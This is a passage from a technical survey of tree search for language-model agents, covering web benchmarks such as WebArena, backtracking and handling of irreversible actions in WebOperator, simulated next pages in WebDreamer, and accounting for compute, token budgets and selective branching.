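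Replaying requires only a list of the actions that led to each state. However, deeper states take longer to return to, and the risk of error grows with each action, since a new forum post or a slow-loading menu can change what a click does. If each action has the same effect as before 98% of the time, a five-step path replays correctly 90% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 20 such replays fails is 87%. After a failed replay, an agent that doesn't compare the page with its record will continue from the wrong state.

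Undoing an action is quick where the environment supports it. In *Clearing the Fog* (2026), an agent in the simulated shop WebShop presses the site's Back button, and the search tree moves back with the page. The agent in *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026) reopens the web address saved with the earlier node, which restores only what the address determines. *BEAP-Agent* (2026), a depth-first search for graphical interfaces, treats each state as a unique page configuration, so two identical-looking lists of flights would count as one state even if only one had flight A in the basket.

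### Actions that nothing can reverse

None of these methods can undo the purchase of a non-refundable ticket. Replay can make things worse, because replaying a path that includes an order on a live site places a second order.

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh et al., 2024) suggests adding a classifier that predicts which actions are destructive and stops the search from trying them. Designers who know the site can instead write rules, such as one that keeps the agent away from the checkout page. Either approach works if the agent only has to find something, but some tasks, such as placing an order or posting on a forum, require an irreversible action. For these tasks, the agent should finish exploring before it takes that action, as the booking search did when it compared itineraries before paying.

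For content management systems, whose forms are predictable, *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) recommends planning the full sequence of steps in advance, so that the agent can check each one before it touches the live form. It recommends step-by-step planning for pages that change or reveal information gradually, because a plan made in advance would depend on things the agent hasn't seen yet.

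### The first tree search on realistic websites

Koh and colleagues were the first to show that tree search helps LLM agents on realistic web tasks. They tested it on two benchmarks built from working copies of popular kinds of website. WebArena has 812 tasks on a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site, a content management system and a map. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks on a shop, a forum and a classified-ads site, and requires the agent to interpret images. The researchers hosted the sites themselves, so they could reset them at any time.

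Their method is a best-first search in the actual website:

1. Take the state with the highest priority from the waiting list. GPT-4o reads the task and the screenshots so far, then rates the state as a success (1), on track (0.5) or a failure (0). It does this 20 times, and the average is the state's score.
2. If the score passes a threshold, or the search has examined 20 states, stop and go to the best state found.
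3. Otherwise, ask the agent for its next action 20 times and keep the five most common answers. Try each one, and add the resulting page to the waiting list with its parent's score as its priority.
4. Reset the site, replay the actions that lead to the next state on the list, and repeat.

Using the parent's score in step 3 saves time because scoring every new page immediately would require more resets. But it also gives all five new pages the same priority, so the agent has to go back to them to find out which is best.

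The search used k = 5 candidate actions (b in the paper), depth d = 5 and a search budget of 20 states. The agent could take at most five actions per task.

| Benchmark and model | Without search | With search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VisualWebArena, GPT-4o | 18.9% | 26.4% |
| VisualWebArena, Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| WebArena, GPT-4o | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| WebArena, Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | 10.1% |

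Longer attempts without search didn't produce the same gain. GPT-4o solved 19.8% of VisualWebArena when it could take 30 actions instead of five.

Search helped most on tasks of medium length. On VisualWebArena tasks that take a person up to three actions, success rose from 34.2% to 42.3%. On tasks of four to nine actions it rose from 12.7% to 22.2%, and on tasks of ten or more it rose from 10.2% to 14.9%. The agent was limited to five actions, so it could not complete many of the longest tasks however well it searched.

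The baseline agent often undid its own progress. In one task, it had to add two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. It added the first, then returned to the homepage and lost track of the task. With search, the same model tried other sequences of actions, abandoned those that failed, and found both items.

### What made the search work

Koh and colleagues varied the settings on 200 VisualWebArena tasks, keeping the budget at 20 states.

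| Depth | Candidate actions | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 1 | 24.5% |
| 1 | 3 | 26.0% |
| 1 | 5 | 32.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 31.5% |
| 2 | 5 | 35.0% |
| 3 | 5 | 35.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 37.0% |

Trying five actions and looking one step ahead produced 60% of the total gain. Going from depth 2 to depth 5 added only four tasks out of 200, which could be chance. At full depth, increasing the budget from five states to 20 raised the share of tasks solved from 32.0% to 37.0%.

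The evaluator made as much difference as the size of the tree. When GPT-4o rated each state once, the search solved 28.5% of tasks. Averaging five ratings raised this to 32.5%, and averaging 20 raised it to 37.0%. With 20 ratings per state from LLaVA, a weaker open model, the search solved 30.0%, slightly more than with a single GPT-4o rating.

The researchers also replaced the evaluator with the benchmark's own success check, which raised the result to 43.5%. Some of the tasks that still failed may need more than five actions, or an action that the agent never proposed. Like the oracle in Chen and colleagues' experiment, this check gives no credit for partial progress.

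Koh and colleagues also tested re-ranking with the same evaluator and found that its success rate levelled off at 30% after about seven attempts. They estimate that five attempts take about as much computation as a search with a budget of five, which solved 32.0% of tasks. The difference is too small to show which method is better for the same amount of computation, but a larger search budget raised success further, while more attempts did not. Re-ranking is also riskier on a live site because the agent has to finish every attempt, including any purchases, before the evaluator can compare them.

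With a budget of 20, the search can require up to 20 times as many model calls as the greedy agent. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, timed this search on the three VisualWebArena sites. It averaged 749 to 972 seconds per task, against 68 to 88 for a greedy agent.

### How WebOperator checks the way back

Resetting the site is possible only in a sandbox. WebOperator, which Dihan and colleagues released in December 2025, instead looks for a short route back to an earlier state and tests it before using it.

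1. Find the nearest checkpoint on the path to the target state. A checkpoint is a page that stays the same after a refresh and has a different address from the page before it.
2. Open the checkpoint's address in a new browser tab.
3. Before replaying each remaining action, find the button, link or field that it uses. Compare that element and its surroundings with the record from the first visit.
4. If they differ, close the new tab, drop the action that the agent wanted to try from there, and choose another. The original tab stays as it was.
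5. If everything matches, continue in the new tab.

The comparison covers only the part of the page around the element, because live pages rarely match exactly. The new tab protects the page that the agent has open but not the site's database, because both tabs use the same account and server. The program therefore has to identify destructive actions, and it checks for them twice.

Before an action, the program treats clicking a button or pressing Enter as potentially destructive, unless the button has a harmless label such as "search" or "refresh". After the action, it inspects the browser's network requests. GET requests normally only fetch data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something. If the action changed something, the program discards every earlier state and starts a new tree from the current page.

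Starting a new tree keeps the agent from returning to states that no longer exist, but it doesn't undo a ticket purchase. Preventing a bad purchase depends on the first check and on a rule that generally favours safe actions early in the search. The first check is cautious, since only about 37% of the actions it flagged were destructive. That figure doesn't measure how many destructive actions it missed.

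### How much of the gain comes from search

With GPT-4o, WebOperator solved 54.6% of WebArena tasks. Among earlier tree-search agents using the same model, Koh and colleagues' search solved 19.2%, Branch-and-Browse 35.8% and WebPilot 37.2%.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the search method. Dihan and colleagues took the earlier results from the original papers, which used different agent software and counted budgets differently. WebOperator's budget is 20 steps for the whole task, Koh and colleagues allowed 20 states for each search, and the other two allowed 10 per subtask. WebOperator's prompt also includes examples from runs that other researchers recorded on WebArena's own sites. ScribeAgent, which doesn't use tree search, solved 53.0%.

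Success rose from 24.4% with a budget of five steps to 42.7% with ten and 54.6% with 20. Part of this increase would occur even without exploring alternatives, because an agent with only five steps can't finish a longer task even if it makes no mistakes.

The ablations are more informative. Dihan and colleagues started with a ReAct agent and added one component at a time, testing on 155 tasks from WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. The table combines some of the steps.

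| Version of the agent | Tasks solved | Success rate | Actions generated per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct agent | 74 | 47.7% | 9.3 |
| Offers only actions that the page allows | 76 | 49.0% | 9.2 |
| Rejects invalid actions before trying them | 83 | 53.5% | 8.7 |
| Generates several varied actions and merges duplicates | 85 | 54.8% | 25.3 |
| Adds a simple tree search | 80 | 51.6% | 24.8 |
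| Adds checkpoints and handling of destructive actions | 80 | 51.6% | 27.1 |
| Adds rules for choosing the next action | 91 | 58.7% | 29.7 |
| Checks the way back in a separate tab | 93 | 60.0% | 31.3 |

The full system solved 19 more tasks than the ReAct agent, and 11 of those came from better action handling, before the researchers added any search. Rejecting invalid actions was especially worthwhile because it added seven solved tasks and reduced the number of actions. With a simple tree search added, the agent solved five fewer tasks. The finished search solved eight more tasks than the best single-action version but generated over three times as many actions. With 155 tasks, each success rate has a sampling error of about four points, so a gain of eight tasks is suggestive but not conclusive.

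Most of the gain from search appeared when the researchers added the rules for choosing the next action. Those rules postpone both destructive actions and the decision to finish, so a greedy agent that checked its work before finishing might get some of the same benefit. The tab check itself added two successful tasks.

WebOperator returned to an earlier state at least once in about 40% of the tasks it solved on the full benchmark, and five or more times in fewer than 3%. It might have solved some of these tasks without going back, so at most about 40% of its successes depended on backtracking.

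WebOperator also works on real websites, which can't be reset. On 129 tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark of live sites, it solved 63.6%, compared with 48.8% for AgentOccam, an agent without tree search. On Google Search, where the route to the answer is usually short, AgentOccam did slightly better.

Differences in the basic agent can affect results more than adding search does. In *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026), a ReAct agent with GPT-4o solved 13.9% of WebArena-Lite, while Dihan and colleagues' ReAct agent solved 47.7% with a version of the same model. This 34-point gap is more than six times the gain from adding search to WebOperator. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these percentages don't show what the best agents of 2026 can do on these sites.

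### Learning a site instead of searching it

Tree search explores a site from scratch for every task and discards most of what it finds. *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that keeps what it learns for later tasks. After each task, GPT-4o writes descriptions of useful pages, with their addresses, and general instructions for common jobs, such as finding a particular forum. Before the next task, it selects up to five of each and adds them to the agent's prompt.

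The table compares this with Koh and colleagues' search. All the agents use GPT-4o.

| Agent | WebArena | VisualWebArena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Koh and colleagues, without search | 15.0% | 18.9% |
| Koh and colleagues, with tree search | 19.2% | 26.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, without notes | 24.3% | 26.2% |
| Liu and colleagues, with notes from its own earlier tasks | 33.2% | 31.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, with notes from human demonstrations as well | 36.7% | Not tested |

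Without search or notes, Liu and colleagues' starting agent already matched the tree search on VisualWebArena and beat it on WebArena. It ran in BrowserGym, software that gives the agent more information about which parts of a page are visible and clickable, and it could take up to 30 actions. Search might have improved this stronger agent too, but much of what search gained for the 2024 agent was available with less computation from a better description of the page and a higher step limit.

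On WebArena, notes from the agent's own tasks increased input tokens by 11%, and adding the demonstrations brought the increase to 17%. Liu and colleagues didn't directly measure the saving over tree search, but they estimate it as "dozens of times" in one passage and at least three times in another.

The notes seem to help with more than repeating known answers. WebArena creates up to five tasks from each template. On the forum site, the share of templates with at least one solved task rose from 44.7% to 60.0%, so the agent solved new kinds of task. With notes, it could still do 93% of what it could do without them.

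Combining notes with exploration can also work better than using either alone. On the forum tasks, notes alone gave 37.7%, re-ranking (picking the best of three attempts) gave 43.1%, and the two together gave 52.6%. Liu and colleagues used re-ranking for this test because tree search was too expensive.

This method requires the agent to work on the same sites repeatedly. An agent that starts without demonstrations has no notes for its first task, and notes from failed attempts can mislead it. In a text-only version of the WebArena benchmark, the success rate rose from 31.4% to 33.5% when the agent learned only from attempts that the benchmark had confirmed as successful.

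### Simulating the next page

WebDreamer, the method from Gu and colleagues, avoids going back by predicting outcomes before it acts. At each step, the model proposes several actions and filters out the irrelevant ones. GPT-4o then describes how the page would change after each remaining action and scores the predicted result on the same three-level scale Koh and colleagues used. The agent takes the highest-scoring action on the real site, looks at the resulting page, and repeats the process.

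| Measure | Greedy agent | WebDreamer | Tree search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VisualWebArena, 233 tasks | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Average seconds per task, by site | 68–88 | 179–234 | 749–972 |
| Online-Mind2Web, 100 tasks on live sites | 26.0% | 37.0% | Not feasible |
| Mind2Web-Live, 104 tasks on live sites | 20.2% | 25.0% | Not feasible |

On VisualWebArena, tree search solved about six more tasks than WebDreamer but took over four times as long. On the live sites, only simulation was possible. Part of WebDreamer's gain could have come from comparing several actions rather than predicting their results. To test this, Gu and colleagues removed the predictions and scored the actions directly on the shopping tasks. That version beat the greedy agent only slightly.

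WebDreamer looks one step ahead. With two or three steps it still beat the greedy agent, but by less. The pages the model predicted tended to include whatever button the agent needed next. Every simulated path then seemed to lead towards the goal, and the scores no longer distinguished good first actions from bad ones. Tree search on the real site doesn't have this problem, because the agent can only click on what exists.

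Later work trained models specifically to predict pages. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* tested whether a prediction contains enough detail to identify what an action does. A judge model read the prediction and chose between the page that the action actually produced and a page produced by a different action. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Model that makes the prediction | Correct page identified |
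| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% |
| WebWorld-8B, trained to predict full pages | 70.2% |
| WebDreamer's own 7B model, trained to describe changes | 74.5% |
| An 8B model trained on this matching task | 80.8% |

GPT-4o's result is hard to reconcile with Gu and colleagues' finding that its predictions helped their agent. Perhaps a prediction can help an evaluator decide whether an action makes sense for the task even if the prediction leaves out the details that identify the page. The judge in the matching test saw neither the task nor the current page, so it couldn't use predictions that way.

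The best model's predictions were then tested with a GPT-4o agent on WebArena-Lite. Acting greedily, the agent solved 13.9% of tasks. Choosing among five proposed actions raised this to 21.8%, and adding the predictions raised it to 28.5%. Comparing alternatives and predicting their results therefore each contributed about half the gain. The predictor was trained on recordings from WebArena's sites, so it may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

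In *Beyond State Consistency* (2026), simulating five candidate actions raised GPT-4o from 19.0% to 26.5% on WebShop, using seven model calls per step. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that WMA, a similar method, performed competitively with tree-search agents at much lower cost.

WebDreamer has to take one of its candidate actions even if they all look bad. The agent in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead sends the reasons for the low scores back to the model and requests new candidates before acting on the site. It solved 24.5% of the 233 VisualWebArena tasks and 16.0% of 300 live-site tasks, which is 1.8 and 1.3 points more than earlier methods, or about four more tasks on each benchmark.

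### When the rules are known in advance

Simulation is most reliable when the designer can state exactly what each action does. *GATS* (Williams and Nowicki, 2026) represents a state as a set of facts and lists the facts that each action requires, adds and removes. For example, "use resource" might require a resource, remove it, and add "step 2 complete". For actions without such a list, GATS uses the most common result in its logs, and it asks an LLM only if the logs don't help. If two sequences of actions lead to the same facts, GATS stores them as one state, which avoids the duplicate states that Sharon describes.

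GATS solved all 100 tasks constructed for its evaluation without calling an LLM during planning. Language Agent Tree Search, using the small open model Llama 3.2, solved 92% with about 37 LLM calls per task, and ReAct solved 64%.

The comparison is uneven. As Williams and Nowicki acknowledge, GATS had the exact rules for every action, while the other two agents had to infer them. GATS's evaluator also used those rules to calculate the shortest distance from each state to the goal. A greedy agent with the same kind of score solved 100% of the tasks too, so these tasks provide no evidence that search helps when the score is exact. With a budget of five evaluations per step, GATS solved only 84%, because it could run out of evaluations before trying the right action.

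A second set of 120 tasks includes some labelled "web navigation", such as booking a flight, but these also use made-up actions with known rules, not websites. Williams and Nowicki project that in an open environment, rules would cover about 60% of predictions, logs about 30% and the LLM the rest, but they haven't measured this. They recommend GATS for tools and programming interfaces whose effects a designer can write down. An airline's booking interface might qualify if its documentation specifies what each request changes, including which requests charge the card.

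## What search costs and how to cut the cost

A greedy agent calls the model once per step. A search uses extra computation to explore branches it later abandons, score branches against each other, and run any rollouts. It also needs extra time to restore earlier states. A designer can calculate most of this overhead before running anything.

### Counting the calls

Beam search is the easiest case because it does much the same work on every task. At the first level there is only the starting state, so the program makes one proposal call, in which the model lists k candidates. At each of the remaining d − 1 levels, it extends b states with one call each. The number of proposal calls is

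1 + b(d − 1)

Each of these calls adds k new states. If the evaluator scores every state m times, the number of evaluation calls is

k × m × [1 + b(d − 1)]

For Game of 24, Yao and colleagues used a beam width of 5, a depth of 3 and three ratings per state. If the model proposes eight steps each time, the count is as follows.

| Level | States extended | Proposal calls | New states | Evaluation calls |
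| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 120 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 120 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 88 | 264 |

That makes 275 calls, compared with one for a single-pass plan and three for a greedy agent. Evaluation accounts for 96% of them, so it is the first thing to reduce. Rating each state once instead of three times would cut the total to 99 calls but make the scores noisier. An exact checker could replace the 120 evaluations at the last level, where every state is a finished answer, and cut the total from 275 to 155.

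If the program makes a separate call for each candidate, the formula changes and the 11 proposal calls become 88. Li (2025) counts calls this way in *Chain-in-Tree*, summing k × min(b, kᵗ) over the levels t = 0 to d − 1. The minimum matters when k is smaller than b, because the beam then takes more than one level to fill. For example, with k = 3, b = 5 and d = 3, the levels need 3, 9 and 15 calls.

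In Monte Carlo tree search, rollouts can account for the largest share of model calls. Suppose a search runs 50 rounds on a 20-step task, and each rollout averages ten steps. If each round takes one call to propose an action, ten to play the rollout and one to score the result, the search makes 600 calls, compared with 20 for a greedy agent.

Acting in an environment adds overhead, such as the resets and replayed actions that slow down tree search on websites. Tools can also have fees and usage limits. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) therefore gives the agent one budget for tool calls and another for generated tokens. It counts only successful calls, each as one unit, so a designer who pays for failed calls or waits for them needs to count those too.

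### What Tree of Thoughts cost in tokens and dollars

Calls can range from a rating of a few words to a full chain of reasoning that takes a paragraph. Yao and colleagues report what their Game of 24 experiments cost with GPT-4 in 2023. The last two columns of the table divide tokens and cost by the share of puzzles solved.

| Method | Tokens generated | Cost per puzzle | Solved | Tokens per solved puzzle | Cost per solved puzzle |
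| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 1,800 | $0.13 | 33% | 5,500 | $0.39 |
| Best of 100 chains | 6,700 | $0.47 | 49% | 13,700 | $0.96 |
| *Tree of Thoughts*, b = 5 | 5,500 | $0.74 | 74% | 7,400 | $1.00 |

A single chain averaged 67 tokens, so the search generated about 82 times as many. This multiple is much smaller than 275 because most of the calls were short ratings. In the writing task, search generated only four to five times as many tokens as a chain because nearly all of the search's tokens went into full passages. Yao and colleagues give a general range of 5 to 100 times.

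Search generated fewer tokens than 100 chains but cost 57% more, probably because GPT-4 had to read more prompt text. One request can return many independent chains and is charged for the prompt once, while a search sends a new prompt for every state it extends or scores. The paper lists only 1,400 prompt tokens per puzzle for the search. At GPT-4's prices then, 3 cents per thousand prompt tokens and 6 cents per thousand generated tokens, the search would have cost $0.37 per puzzle, but the reported cost was $0.74. About 14,000 prompt tokens would give $0.74, so the 1,400 figure probably has a misplaced decimal point.

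Model prices have fallen sharply since then, so the ratios are more useful than the dollar amounts. Yao and colleagues also point out two savings their program didn't use. It could stop as soon as it finds a solution, and it could narrow the beam when the evaluator rates some states "impossible".

### Why calls, tokens, money and time give different rankings

The search used far fewer tokens per solved puzzle than 100 chains but cost slightly more money. The ranking can change again when they are compared by time, because some calls can run at once and others have to wait for earlier results.

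In beam search, all the proposals at one level can run in parallel, and then all the evaluations can. The 275 calls therefore take six rounds if enough machines are free. On a 20-step task with the same settings, beam search makes 2,400 calls in 40 rounds. The Monte Carlo search described above makes 600 calls, but it could take far longer because almost every call depends on the one before it.

Xu and colleagues measured this with Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and programming problems. They compared several search methods against re-ranking 16 complete answers, and the table shows each method's cost as a percentage of the cost of re-ranking.

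| Method | Tokens generated | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Re-ranking | 100% | 100% |
| Beam search | 69% | 224% |
| Width-limited tree search | 141% | 697% |
| Adaptive-branching Monte Carlo tree search | 232% | 1,214% |
| Q* | 321% | 1,185% |
| Standard Monte Carlo tree search | 430% | 1,309% |

Beam search generated a third fewer tokens than re-ranking but took more than twice as long, because it waits for scores at every step. The last three methods took nearly the same time, although their token counts differed by almost a factor of two. The slowdown of at least 10 to 20 times that Chen and colleagues report for tree search therefore also depends partly on their software and hardware.

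These times are probably averages over many problems running at once. Re-ranking took 1.19 seconds per problem for about 15,000 tokens, which is too fast for one problem running alone on the four graphics processors used. A single answer would take longer, and the ratios between methods could be different.

Caching can save both money and time. When several requests begin with the same text, the server can keep its internal results for that text and process only what follows. Suppose an agent samples 20 candidate actions in separate calls, each with the same 10,000-token history. Without caching, the model reads 200,000 tokens. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached text, caching reduces the bill to that of 29,000 tokens at the normal price. Tree search can benefit greatly because branches from a common state share most of their text. The search loses this benefit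 if it returns to a branch after the cache has expired, or if the program changes the beginning of the prompt between calls.

### A common way to report compute

In *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei and colleagues propose that papers report four quantities separately: the computation for proposing steps, for evaluating them and for external checks such as running code, and the total time. They estimate the computation for one task x as

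C_total(x) ≈ 2 · P_policy · T_policy(x) + 2 · P_eval · T_eval(x) + C_verify(x)

- P_policy and P_eval are the numbers of parameters in the model that proposes steps and the model that evaluates them.
- T_policy and T_eval are the numbers of tokens each model processes.
- C_verify is the cost of external checks.
- The factor 2 is there because a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token.

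Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model generates 20,000 tokens and a 70-billion-parameter evaluator reads them all once. Generation takes 3.2 × 10¹⁴ operations and evaluation takes 2.8 × 10¹⁵, which is 90% of the total. A paper that reports only generated tokens would leave out the evaluation.

Xu and colleagues count only the tokens used to generate answers, not those used to evaluate them. In their Qwen3 experiments, the same model also judged partial solutions, using its "thinking" mode to write out a chain of reasoning before each judgment. A search that judges every step calls this evaluator far more often than re-ranking does, so the published token counts understate the extra computation that search requires.

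Wei and colleagues conclude that a fair comparison of how much computation past papers' methods use requires rerunning them, because many papers leave out the evaluator's tokens, use different hardware and start from models of very different sizes. They recommend plotting accuracy against computation and reporting tokens per solved task. They also suggest spending roughly 20% to 30% of the computation on evaluation, since an evaluator that uses more computation leaves less for exploring.

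The formula is a rough guide. It treats every parameter as active for every token, which is wrong for models that use only some of their parameters at a time, and it ignores the extra computation needed to attend to a long context. It also omits tool fees and environment resets, which an agent designer should list separately.

### What an extra success costs

Suppose a greedy agent solves 60% of tasks at $1 a task, and a search agent solves 75% at $8 a task. The average cost per solved task is $1.67 for the greedy agent and $10.67 for the search agent, but the decision to switch depends on the cost of each extra success. Switching costs $7 more per task and solves 15 more tasks in every hundred, so each extra success costs $7 / 0.15, or about $47. Searching every task is worthwhile only if a solved task is worth more than that.

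Running the greedy agent first and searching only when it fails is cheaper. Every task then costs $1, and 40% of them cost another $8, for an average of $4.20. This combination solves at least 75% of tasks, because it keeps any that the greedy agent solves but the search would have missed. The cost of each extra success falls to $3.20 / 0.15, or about $21, and is lower if there are any such tasks.

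The calculation assumes a checker that catches every failed attempt, accepts every successful one and takes very little compute. Game of 24 has such a checker. In programming, a test suite comes close if it covers everything the user wanted, but most research and web tasks have nothing as reliable. The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt does no lasting damage.

Suppose instead that the checker accepts one failure in five and rejects one success in ten. The agent then searches on 38% of tasks, and the average cost falls slightly to $4.04. If the search solves everything the greedy agent can solve, the combination succeeds on 72% of tasks, and each extra success costs about $25. On 8% of tasks, the agent returns a wrong result that the checker approved, which may do more harm than the higher cost per extra success.

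Tasks that the greedy agent fails are likely to be harder and more expensive to search. If search costs $12 on these tasks, the average cost per task rises to $5.80 and each extra success costs $32. A designer should therefore measure search costs on the tasks that the greedy agent failed.

If the first attempt costs g and succeeds with probability p, and the search costs s, trying the first attempt before searching is cheaper on average than searching immediately when p is greater than g/s. In the example, the greedy agent would need to solve only 12.5% of tasks to break even. In the Game of 24, the threshold is 18%, and one hundred direct answers, which cost $0.13 per puzzle, include a correct one for 33% of puzzles. Running *Tree of Thoughts* only on the remaining puzzles would reduce the average total cost per puzzle from $0.74 to $0.63 and solve at least as many.

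### Budgets that are too small and budgets that go unused

A token budget can also be a poor fit for the search method. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) gave two tree search methods between 3,000 and 10,000 output tokens per problem and recorded how often each produced a complete answer, right or wrong.

The first method, DPTS (dynamic parallel tree search), is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. It explores freely until it has found five complete solutions, then continues only from states that score higher than the best solution so far. The second, SSDP (semantic similarity dynamic pruning), merges sibling states if the cosine similarity of their text embeddings is above 0.75. It then permanently discards the unexplored branches of the state it merged into the other.

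| Problems and model | DPTS, 3,000 tokens | DPTS, 10,000 tokens | SSDP, 3,000 tokens | SSDP, 10,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500, Llama 3B | 29.4% | 71.2% | 68.8% | 81.8% |
| MATH-500, Llama 8B | 26.0% | 68.8% | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3B | 50.0% | 69.7% | 42.7% | 41.7% |
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 67.4% | 99.2% | 94.2% | 93.6% |

At the smallest budget, DPTS gave no answer on up to 74% of the MATH-500 problems because it used up its tokens on partial solutions. A single pass might have finished an answer with the same number of tokens. DPTS improved steadily with more budget, and its accuracy on MATH-500 with the 3B model rose from 23.4% to 45.5%.

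SSDP found answers sooner but used only about 2,000 tokens on average, regardless of its budget. On GSM8K with the 3B model, it ran out of states to extend on 1,308 of the 1,319 problems, even with a 3,000-token budget, and its accuracy stayed near 24%. The 8B model reached about 57% under the same rule. Mahila and colleagues think the smaller model represents different lines of reasoning as more alike, so a fixed threshold merges states that should stay separate.

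On MATH-500, with a budget of 10,000 tokens, SSDP still produced answers more often than DPTS while using a fraction of that budget, so it isn't necessarily the worse method. But a larger budget barely helps it. To use spare tokens, an operator would have to run it again with a stricter merging rule or switch to another search method.

Recording why each search stopped shows what is going wrong. If most runs use up the budget without finding an answer, the search is too wide for the budget, and if most run out of states to explore, the pruning is too aggressive. Actual token use is also worth checking, because a search can exceed its budget. DPTS averaged about 4,000 tokens on a budget of 3,000 because the program checked the limit only after finishing each batch of steps.

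Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, trace part of this problem to the selection rule. The usual rule is based on scores and visit counts, and the budget only determines when the search stops. They propose rules that also use the number of tokens left to decide whether to branch or continue an existing path. Even without such a rule, a program can reserve enough tokens to complete the best partial answer. If a typical answer takes 800 tokens, a search with a budget of 3,000 should stop exploring at about 2,200.

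### Limiting the width

With at most W states per level, D levels and a target of N finished answers, the width-limited search from Xu and colleagues generates at most

W × D + N

steps. In the Qwen3 experiments on mathematics, W was 8, N was 16 and answers could have 16 steps of 512 tokens, so the limit is 144 steps. A full tree with only two branches per state would have over 130,000. The optional deletion rule weakens this guarantee, because it frees places that the search can fill again. The limit then becomes (N + 1) × W × D + N, or 2,192 steps.

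Any search with a fixed budget avoids exponential growth, so the cap mainly changes how the search distributes its steps. The averages for Qwen3-14B on mathematics, coding and logic problems show how much each part of the method contributes.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 41.2% | 115,400 |
| Beam search, larger setting | 40.7% | 47,900 |
| Beam search, smaller setting | 41.3% | 20,800 |
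| Width limit alone | 41.7% | 20,900 |
| Width limit and early stopping | 42.2% | 13,600 |
| Width limit and deletion | 44.9% | 43,000 |
| Width limit, early stopping and deletion | 45.7% | 29,700 |

The width limit by itself matched the accuracy of Monte Carlo tree search with less than a fifth of the tokens, but the smaller beam search was equally accurate with the same number of tokens. On these figures, the extra accuracy came mostly from deletion, which makes the search try different openings, although Xu and colleagues credit the core structure with most of the improvement. A budget can easily be too large, since more than doubling the tokens for beam search didn't improve its accuracy.

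Early stopping ends the search when two finished answers agree. Requiring four to agree raised accuracy from 40.7% to 41.5% on two sets of competition problems, but more than doubled the number of tokens generated. The rule suits tasks with short answers that a program can compare. Two correct programs or two good travel plans may look different, so an agent would usually need to test the result instead.

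### Branching only where it is needed

Many steps have one obvious continuation, and a search that branches there wastes computation generating several versions of it. In Li's Chain-in-Tree method, the agent decides before each expansion whether to branch. If a step looks routine, the agent takes it without branching, as a greedy agent would; otherwise the search branches as usual.

Li tested two ways of deciding whether to branch. In the first, the model proposes one step and a judge model assesses whether alternatives are worth exploring. In the second, the model proposes several steps, and the search continues without branching if at least half of them are effectively the same.

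The saving depends on where the routine steps are. In the beam search example with separate proposal calls, the full search generates 88 candidates. If the first step is routine, the program generates one candidate there, eight at the second level and 40 at the third, or 49 in total. If the first two steps are both routine, it generates only ten. Skipping branches early saves the most because the beam widens later. It is also the riskiest, because an early mistake can rule out every good plan, as the experiments on knowledge graphs showed.

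Li compared selective branching with full search on 100 problems each from GSM8K and MATH-500. The table covers the version with a judge. Each accuracy cell lists full search first and selective branching second.

| Proposes steps | Judges branching | Search | GSM8K accuracy | Time saved | MATH-500 accuracy | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | Beam | 98% → 97% | 77% | 87% → 86% | 78% |
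| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | Monte Carlo | 97% → 97% | 80% | 87% → 88% | 82% |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | Beam | 79% → 73% | 73% | 39% → 27% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | Monte Carlo | 80% → 68% | 75% | 39% → 36% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-32B | Beam | 79% → 77% | 71% | 39% → 36% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-32B | Monte Carlo | 80% → 76% | 76% | 39% → 37% | 65% |

Selective branching was about five times faster and just as accurate when the stronger model filled both roles, but it lost up to 12 points of accuracy when the weaker model was the judge. With the weaker judge, beam search with selective branching scored below the 34% that a single chain of thought reached on MATH-500. Most of the loss disappeared when Qwen3 judged the steps, so deciding when to branch requires a good evaluator, as the search itself does.

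The abstract reports savings of 75% to 85%, but total running time fell by that much in only half of the 14 settings. In the others, it fell by 40% to 75%. Qwen3-32B also scored 96% on GSM8K with a single chain, and an 80% saving is less impressive when search adds only one or two points.

The version based on agreement was less dependable. Li counts four failures in 14 settings for one way of grouping the steps, and the worst took 63% longer than the full search. In that setting, the method still reduced the work on 73% of the problems, but a few very deep or wide trees more than offset the reduction. Limiting the length of each chain and the size of each tree would be a sensible precaution. Li proves that the judge version never increases the number of proposal calls, but the proof excludes the judge's own calls.

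### Using disagreement to set the number of branches

In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) vary the amount of branching, using fewer branches when the proposed steps are similar. They first ran a large beam search on GSM8K, with up to 20 candidates per state, and found that most continuations from the same state were near-duplicates that led to few different answers. When the candidates for the next step were similar, the continuations after them usually were too, so the program can predict which branches will be redundant before expanding them.

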